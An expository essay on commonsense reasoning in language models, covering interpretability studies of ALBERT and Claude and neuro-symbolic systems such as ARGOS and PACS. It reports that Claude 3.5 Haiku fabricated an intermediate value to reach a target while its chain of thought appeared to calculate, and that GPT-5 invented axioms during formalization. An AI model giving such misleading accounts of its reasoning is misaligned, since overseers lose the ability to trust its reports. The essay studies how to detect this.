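Winograd schemas are a better test case for common sense. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) traced how ALBERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, resolves them. One example pairs "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" with a version ending in "available". The researchers replaced the pronoun with a blank.

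While ALBERT processed the first sentence, they replaced its internal activity for one word in one layer with the activity from the second sentence. They measured the effect by comparing its preference for the right name before and after:

E = [ P(Paul) / P(George) ] before ÷ [ P(Paul) / P(George) ] after

As an invented example, suppose ALBERT's odds for Paul over George were 4 to 1 before the swap and 1 to 2 afterwards. The effect would be 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8. An effect of 1 would mean that the swap didn't change the odds.

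By repeating this for every word and layer, Yamakoshi and colleagues traced how information moved through the network. In the early layers, only the swap at "successful" had much effect. In the middle layers, swaps at other words began to matter, including "tried to call" and, oddly, the comma. Swaps at the two names began to matter later still. Of ALBERT's 64 *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, 23 had a clear effect somewhere. Roughly, two heads spread information from "successful" to the rest of the sentence, two more passed it on to the names, and another, in the final layer, connected the blank to one of the names.

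Yamakoshi and colleagues compared this with a version that grammar alone can resolve, in which "They tried to call George but ..." continues with "weren't" or "wasn't". In this version, the information took a more direct route from the verb to the blank. Swapping words with similar meanings, such as "available" and "accessible", had no significant effect. The longer route therefore seems to be related to meaning, although the researchers call their findings preliminary.

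The findings also apply only to sentences that the model got right. ALBERT chose correctly for both versions in 31.5% of the 200 pairs, compared with 94.1% for people, and the main analysis used 58 pairs. GPT-4 scored 67.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, but the researchers couldn't look inside it because OpenAI hadn't released its parameters.

Even for these 58 pairs, we learn where the information went but not why it is the caller who succeeds or fails and the person called who is or isn't available. A logical derivation would need an axiom stating this. In ALBERT, the knowledge is somewhere in the weights, and the experiment doesn't extract it. The model might even have used a shortcut, just as a program could handle "was tasty" by choosing a pie over a boat regardless of the rest of the sentence. An additional analysis suggested that such shortcuts were not the main cause.

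Anthropic's graphs would not have supplied the missing reason either. In ALBERT's last step, the blank attended more to one name than to the other, and Anthropic's method takes such differences in attention as given.

Editing a fact can be another way to test what a model relies on. Yamakoshi and colleagues point to earlier research that traced facts such as the birth years of US presidents to small regions of a network and then erased or changed them. They expect the knowledge behind a Winograd schema to be harder to locate than a single fact like a birth year, because the model has to put it together for the situation at hand. A phone call, for example, involves devices, ringing sounds, busy lines and much else, and which of these matter depends on the question.

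Their experiment also has the familiar problem that it can overlook heads that matter. If either of two heads could do a job alone, switching off just one has no effect, so both wrongly appear unimportant. To rule this out, researchers would have to test combinations of heads. Explaining a network this way can therefore also lead to a combinatorial explosion, since 64 heads have 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

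### Words the model does not write

A method from July 2026 gives up on tracing every connection and instead reads internal activity as a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as the *Jacobian lens*. Researchers calculate how a small change in the activity h of a given layer would alter the network's final activity, both for the current word piece and for later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers J for that layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of each word is then an entry of

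W · J · h

where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. A high score for a word means that activity of this kind tends to make the model write that word at some point, even if it doesn't do so here. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

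The researchers can also swap two words inside the model and watch the effect, as with Texas and California. When they suppress this whole part of the activity, the model still writes fluently and draws many automatic inferences, but it struggles with more complex reasoning that it doesn't write out. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report what is in this part of its activity when asked, and is less able to report the rest.

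This matters for commonsense questions because many of them are easy. If the model chooses the rising sun through one of those automatic inferences, the principle about blocked light may never appear as a word in the lens, and the model may be unable to report it. The studies didn't test this on COPA, but it would fit the evidence that models often settle on answers to easy questions before writing any reasons.

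The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single word piece, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that filters out some of the noise and finds intermediate steps more reliably. But a list containing "sun", "light" and "shadow" would still not show how they are connected, and a reader could easily supply a sensible argument that the model never used.

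### Set beside a derivation

The derivation about the smiling parent listed every premise it used. A graph of a model's features can't list everything the model used, and making the graph readable means leaving out even more. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine tenths of the points, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues produced the simple diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin only after further grouping by hand, which they describe as partly subjective.

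Checking a proof also differs from checking a graph. A program can check a formal proof by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Researchers check a graph by experiment, and each experiment tests only some of its arrows. The Sacramento result confirms that Haiku's answer depended on the Texas features, which is evidence that the explanation is faithful. It doesn't show that Austin is the capital, which the reader would have to look up in an atlas. A valid proof from true premises would justify the answer itself.

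Graphs also take a lot of work. Someone first has to train the imitation network, which Ameisen and colleagues say takes significant resources, although the network can then be used for many prompts. A specialist still has to interpret each graph, using software that takes time to learn. The lens takes less work to use once researchers have computed its tables. A prover, by contrast, produces its derivation as a by-product of finding the answer.

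Almost anyone can understand the summary "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", but people without training can't check it against the graph it summarizes, so they have to trust the researchers who wrote it. They can at least check the argument in a written justification themselves.

Two leading teams have shifted away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, reports that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks' mechanisms to work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos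 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Their chains of thought may therefore reveal less, which makes even partial methods for looking inside the models more valuable.

Partial methods can already expose a false explanation. In one case studied by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a target answer to reach, and its chain of thought looked like a calculation leading to it. The researchers examined the model's internal computation and found that Haiku had worked backward from the target, making up an intermediate value that would produce it.

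## Can a combined system be accurate and still show its reasons?

Haiku could make up an intermediate value because the same network wrote the steps and chose the answer. A *combined system* instead uses a language model for the parts that need English or everyday knowledge, and a *solver*, such as a theorem prover, to work out what follows. If the solver runs last, unlike the prover in CoRg, its derivation produces the answer, but something else must supply its premises.

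### Translating the question for a solver

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, use the simplest arrangement. As *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them, a language model translates the problem into formulas, and a solver computes the answer. For "Everyone who likes tea owns a kettle. Ann likes tea", the model could write:

∀x ( likes(x, tea) → owns(x, kettle) )
likes(ann, tea)

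The solver then derives owns(ann, kettle). That step is certain, but the translation it relies on can contain errors. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists some typical ones. A model may write *like* in one formula and *likes* in another, which a solver treats as unrelated predicates. It may also drop the ∀, forget to close a parenthesis, or add a premise that isn't in the text. A missing parenthesis stops the solver, so the mistake is obvious, but an invented premise can lead to a valid proof of the wrong answer.

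Logic-LM returns the solver's error messages to the model, which then tries to repair the formulas. LINC makes several translations and takes a majority vote. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, compare both with GPT-4 working alone and with their own system:

| Test | GPT-4 with a chain of thought | Logic-LM | LINC | Draft-and-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school admission questions) | 35.1% | 19.6% | 37.8% | 78.4% |
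| ProofWriter (facts and rules in simple English) | 68.1% | 79.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| PrOntoQA (artificial chains of deduction) | 91.0% | 83.0% | – | 99.3% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 74.7% | 88.0% | – | 99.5% |

All three combined systems used GPT-4 for the translation. On the law school questions, which have five options, Logic-LM did no better than guessing, partly because a question counted as wrong if no translation of it would run.

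Draft-and-Prune has the model write several plans in English, each listing the things involved and the rules that apply to them. The model turns each plan into a program, and the solver tests every answer option against it. The system discards any program that leaves no option possible, or more than one, because it has presumably misstated the question. It then takes a vote among the rest. This check catches a forgotten rule that leaves four options open, but not a mistranslation that leaves only one option, if that option is wrong.

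These tests state every rule the solver needs, but everyday questions don't. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on both kinds of problem. In Zebra puzzles, a list of clues determines who lives in which house and with which pet. The clues are complete but there are many possible arrangements to search, and a solver raised the score from 28.2% to 71.7%. In EntailmentBank, conclusions depend partly on rules that the text leaves implicit. GPT-4o scored 81.8% on it alone and 27.4% when it had to write a program in Prolog, a logic programming language.

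The two comparisons aren't quite equal, because GPT-4o had a sample program to imitate for the puzzles but none for EntailmentBank. Without a sample, its Prolog programs solved only 28.9% of the puzzles. So some of the drop on EntailmentBank may come from poor programming, though He and Wang also found that the programs left out implicit rules.

### Letting the model supply the missing premises

In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supply commonsense facts that a text leaves out. Their example is a children's reading exercise in which the reader judges the claim that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A person rejects this by remembering that white reflects light. The text doesn't mention that fact, so a logic solver would return "unknown".

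Their system, ARGOS, repeats four steps:

1. The solver checks whether the premises prove the statement or its negation. If they do, ARGOS stops. If not, the solver lists the simple facts that do follow.
2. The language model answers the question five times, each time with a chain of thought. If the answers agree strongly enough, ARGOS stops and gives the majority answer. The required level of agreement falls with each round.
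3. ARGOS picks one or two facts from the solver's list, preferring those that have a person or thing in common with many others, and has the model complete a rule that starts from them.
4. The model rates whether the new rule is common sense and whether it is relevant. If both ratings are above 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule and returns to step 1.

For the fox, the model could add these three rules:

turns_white(fox, winter) → reflects(fox, sun)
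reflects(fox, sun) → ¬absorbs(fox, sun)
¬absorbs(fox, sun) ∧ turns_white(fox, winter) → ¬absorbs(white, sun)

The solver derives from these that white does not absorb the sun, so the statement is false. Anyone can read the rules, and the third is odd because its conclusion about the colour white in general is based on a single fox. "White surfaces reflect light" would have been a better premise.

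The model's suggestions also spare the solver a search through millions of stored axioms. An earlier way to get this benefit builds the language model into *resolution*, the rule of inference that many refutation provers use. Resolution combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C", and it requires the same A in both. Suppose we know that every teacher gets a parking permit and that Ann is a professor. For Ann, the two formulas are:

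¬teacher(ann) ∨ permit(ann)
professor(ann)

Ordinary resolution can't combine them, because *teacher* and *professor* are different symbols. *Theory resolution* can, if a background theory states that professors are teachers.

In LLM-Tres, a 2024 system by Toroghi and others, a language model replaces the background theory and estimates how likely each such link is. The system multiplies these estimates, as GROK does with its confidence values, and picks the most probable proof. Cotnareanu and colleagues point out that LLM-Tres considers only links between statements already in the question, so it could not have introduced *reflects* for the fox. On puzzles about family relationships, it scored 51% to 53%, where guessing would average 50%.

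### Which steps are proved?

Take the question whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A system like ARGOS could produce this derivation:

| Step | Statement | Formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car has to get washed | washed | trusted: translated from the question |
| 2 | The owner walks or drives | walk ∨ drive | trusted: translated from the question |
| 3 | A car must be at the car wash to be washed | washed → there | trusted: proposed by the model |
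| 4 | The car is at home | home | trusted: proposed by the model |
| 5 | If the car is at home and the owner walks, it won't be at the car wash | home ∧ walk → ¬there | trusted: proposed by the model |
| 6 | If the owner walks, the car won't be at the car wash | walk → ¬there | proved from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | If the owner walks, the car won't get washed | walk → ¬washed | proved from 3 and 6 |
| 8 | The owner doesn't walk | ¬walk | proved from 1 and 7 |
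| 9 | The owner drives | drive | proved from 2 and 8 |

The solver guarantees only that a proved step is true if the trusted steps are true. Without step 3, it would return "unknown". If the model had instead generated the rule that people walk to places within 100 metres, the solver would have derived "walk" in a single valid step.

### Asking a person or searching the web

The premises can also come from the user. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes CORGI, a program that takes commands of the form "if this happens, then do that, because I want this". It tries to prove that the action will achieve the goal, starting from 228 handwritten facts and rules. When it lacks a rule, it asks the user for one.

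One command was to remind the user to bring an umbrella if it was going to rain, because the user wanted to stay dry. CORGI asked how it could know that the user would stay dry. One participant replied that they would have their umbrella. CORGI asked how it could know that, and the participant answered that CORGI would have reminded them to bring it, which completed the proof. Another participant answered the second question by saying that the umbrella would be in their office. CORGI asked how it could know that, and never found a proof.

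Four people who knew CORGI well and 24 who didn't tried ten commands each. Without their answers to its questions, CORGI could not prove that any of the commands would work. With them, it succeeded in 35.0% of the experts' conversations and 15.6% of the newcomers'. Some answers were useless, such as one saying that a home stays dry "if the temperature is above 80". Others were sensible but too complicated for CORGI to parse. CORGI used a small neural network to match different wordings of the same fact, but even perfect matching would have raised the rates to only 45.7% and 21.6%.

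When CORGI does find a proof, it can show users an assumption they had left unstated. Someone who asks to be woken early if it snows, so as to get to work on time, means enough snow to slow the commute. The proof for this command includes the condition that at least two inches of snow fall, and a user who disagrees can change the number.

Prakash, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Knowledge Hunting and Neural Language Models*, searched the web for evidence instead, much as Sharma and colleagues' earlier program had. In one Winograd schema, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. The new program found a sentence about a man who refused to give his full name because he feared for his safety, so by analogy "they" are the councilmen.

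The program then combined such matches with a language model's probabilities, using a logic in which statements can be partly true. Truth values run from 0 to 1, and "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1). If a rule's condition is truer than its conclusion, the program counts a penalty:

penalty = max(0, truth of condition − truth of conclusion)

For example, if the condition "this sentence matches" has the value 0.9 and the conclusion "they are the councilmen" has 0.5, the penalty is 0.4. The program multiplies each penalty by the weight of its rule and searches for the truth values that minimize the total.

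BERT alone got 173 of 273 schemas right (63.4%), and the combined system got 194 (71.1%). The combined system corrected 26 of BERT's mistakes but got five schemas wrong that BERT had right. In "The woman held the girl against her will", BERT gave a slightly higher probability to "her" meaning the woman, and the retrieved text changed the answer to the girl. For a schema about a man who lifted a boy onto his shoulders, the search returned a snippet about a documentary that "lifts the lid" on the lives of female stars. Readers can tell at once that they should ignore that snippet, but they can't check BERT's probabilities this way. Even a good match is only a precedent, though, and the example of the man who withheld his name doesn't explain why councilmen who fear violence would refuse a permit.

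The combined system improved accuracy, but within months the RoBERTa model that Sakaguchi and colleagues trained did far better without any retrieval or logic.

### Does the gain survive better models?

ARGOS assumes that people agree on what is common sense. Its successor, PACS, drops this assumption. If an invitation to a birthday party doesn't mention gifts, sensible people may disagree about whether to bring one. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, therefore sample K different sets of assumptions, L₁ to L_K, and count how many of them lead from the text S to the conclusion c:

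share = (number of sets L_k for which S and L_k together prove c) / K

If seven out of ten sets lead to bringing a gift, the share is 0.7 and the answer is yes. The paper compares PACS and ARGOS with a language model that answers 20 times and takes a majority vote:

| Test | Size of Llama model | Model alone | ARGOS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 8 billion parameters | 71% | 78% | 82% |
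| FOLIO | 70 billion | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| QUAIL | 8 billion | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| QUAIL | 70 billion | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| CosmosQA | 8 billion | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| CosmosQA | 70 billion | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Disamb-QA | 8 billion | 81% | 80% | 88% |
| Disamb-QA | 70 billion | 92% | 83% | 93% |

On FOLIO and QUAIL, PACS helped the larger model about as much as the smaller one. But FOLIO consists of logic problems, and annotators created its gaps by hand, for example by changing "professor" to "teacher" in parts of a text. Restoring such a link takes very little common sense. CosmosQA, which tests everyday reading comprehension, and Disamb-QA, which has ambiguous pronouns, are closer to COPA and Winograd schemas. On these two, PACS raised the larger model's score by only one point, well within the margin of error, and ARGOS lowered its score on Disamb-QA by nine points.

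The arithmetic results from He and Wang also depend on the strength of the model. On school maths problems, having the model write programs raised the score of CodeLlama 13B, a small model, from 22.1% to 38.9%. GPT-4o scored 94.6% without programs and did worse with them. But on the hardest Zebra puzzles, programs raised GPT-4o's score from 8.9% to 62.1%. A solver seems to help most when a problem needs more exact searching than the model can do, and few everyday questions need that much.

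All the models in the table date from 2024. The closest to a test with a newer model is a comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, which scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL by majority vote. PACS with the larger Llama model scored six points higher on FOLIO and four points higher on QUAIL. This shows that a solver can make up for an older model, but it doesn't show whether a solver would improve GPT-OSS. Cotnareanu and colleagues explain that PACS is hard to use with such models because they outline the whole argument before PACS can guide each step. ARGOS can't use closed models because it needs access to their probabilities.

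Translation is another source of error. ARGOS's original tests left out problems whose translations failed. When Cotnareanu and colleagues put these back, accuracy with the small Llama model fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on QUAIL, whose looser English makes translation errors more damaging.

ARGOS uses an average of 18.4 chains of thought per problem, slightly fewer than the 20 used for a majority vote, and the solver adds little computation. But most people ask a model only once, and ARGOS generates about 18 times as much reasoning as a single query.

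ARGOS doesn't always give the user a proof, because it can stop either when the solver has proved the answer or when the model's votes agree. When the researchers removed the voting, the system always gave a proof, but its accuracy on FOLIO dropped from 81% to 59%, lower than that of the model alone.

In a manual check of correct answers on FOLIO, the reasoning was sound for 85% of ARGOS's answers and 72% of those from plain chain-of-thought. When the solver proved the answer, every added premise was correct, relevant and new. Cotnareanu and colleagues call this reasoning "faithful", but they checked whether the argument was good, not whether it produced the answer.

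### Joining Cyc to a language model

Generated premises would be less worrying if the system could check them against a large body of knowledge that people had already approved. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc for this. Cyc could search for arguments against a language model's claims and reject the claims that are false. It could also derive millions or billions of statements that nobody writes down, such as "people believe cats can breathe", and developers could train models on them.

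A language model could also help Cyc with the slow work of adding knowledge by translating English into Cyc's formal language. GPT-3 translated a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The resulting formula looked impressive at first, but it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might be able to repair such drafts with less effort than it would need to translate the English from scratch.

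Their best example comes from a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, in which statistics, rather than a language model, linked mutations in patients' DNA to their diseases. Many of the links were spurious, so Cyc looked for a causal chain to explain each one. In one case, a mutation lay next to a gene whose protein affected a chemical reaction. Some ten steps later, this interfered with the body's breakdown of bone and led to early osteoporosis. The chain also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check for in the patients' records.

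Cyc could explain a given link far faster than it could search for causes unguided. It also supplied reasons that statistics can't, and some of them were testable. Lenat and Marcus give no accuracy figures for this project or for Cyc joined to a language model, so they argue from what each system does well separately. Cyc's gaps would also limit its usefulness as a checker.

### An unexplained choice of premises

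In the car-wash derivation, the solver did the steps that hardly anyone would have got wrong. The difficult part was thinking of the car's location, which the language model did when it proposed step 3. The proof doesn't explain why the model proposed this premise instead of one about short distances. The unexplained step is therefore now the choice of premises rather than the choice of an answer.

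A model could settle on an answer first and then pick premises that lead to it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for this in proofs written in Lean and found it was rare when a model wrote the formulas and the proof together. When these were separate stages, GPT-5 invented axioms while writing the proof, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises while writing the formulas. Comparing the two stages exposed GPT-5's invented axioms, but a second language model acting as judge did not detect DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations. The proof is valid in such cases, so the solver cannot detect the error.

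The usual reply is that people can check a stated premise and reject it, regardless of why the model proposed it. Several systems use this idea. *VeriCoT* translates each step of a chain of thought into logic and identifies the step's premises, which may come from the source text, common sense or earlier steps. A solver checks the logic, and people can read the premises in English. *SymDiag* (2026) tries to separate mistakes in reasoning from mistakes in translation and reports missing premises. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* has the model judge only single facts, such as whether a particular car is at home, and leaves all the logic to a solver.

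The reply is convincing for everyday premises such as step 3. It is weaker if we leave the checking to a machine. In a sample of 50 rules that ARGOS had proposed, the small Llama model's judgments of whether a rule was common sense matched a human reviewer's only 76% of the time. People make mistakes when checking too, as when participants approved invalid plans for capture the flag. They are also more likely to notice a false premise than a missing exception, because the exception isn't written down.

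Rejecting a premise also has a definite effect. If the car is already at the car wash, its owner can delete step 4, and the solver will no longer derive that they should drive. If the owner corrects a sentence in a language model's chain of thought, the model may change its answer or repeat it.
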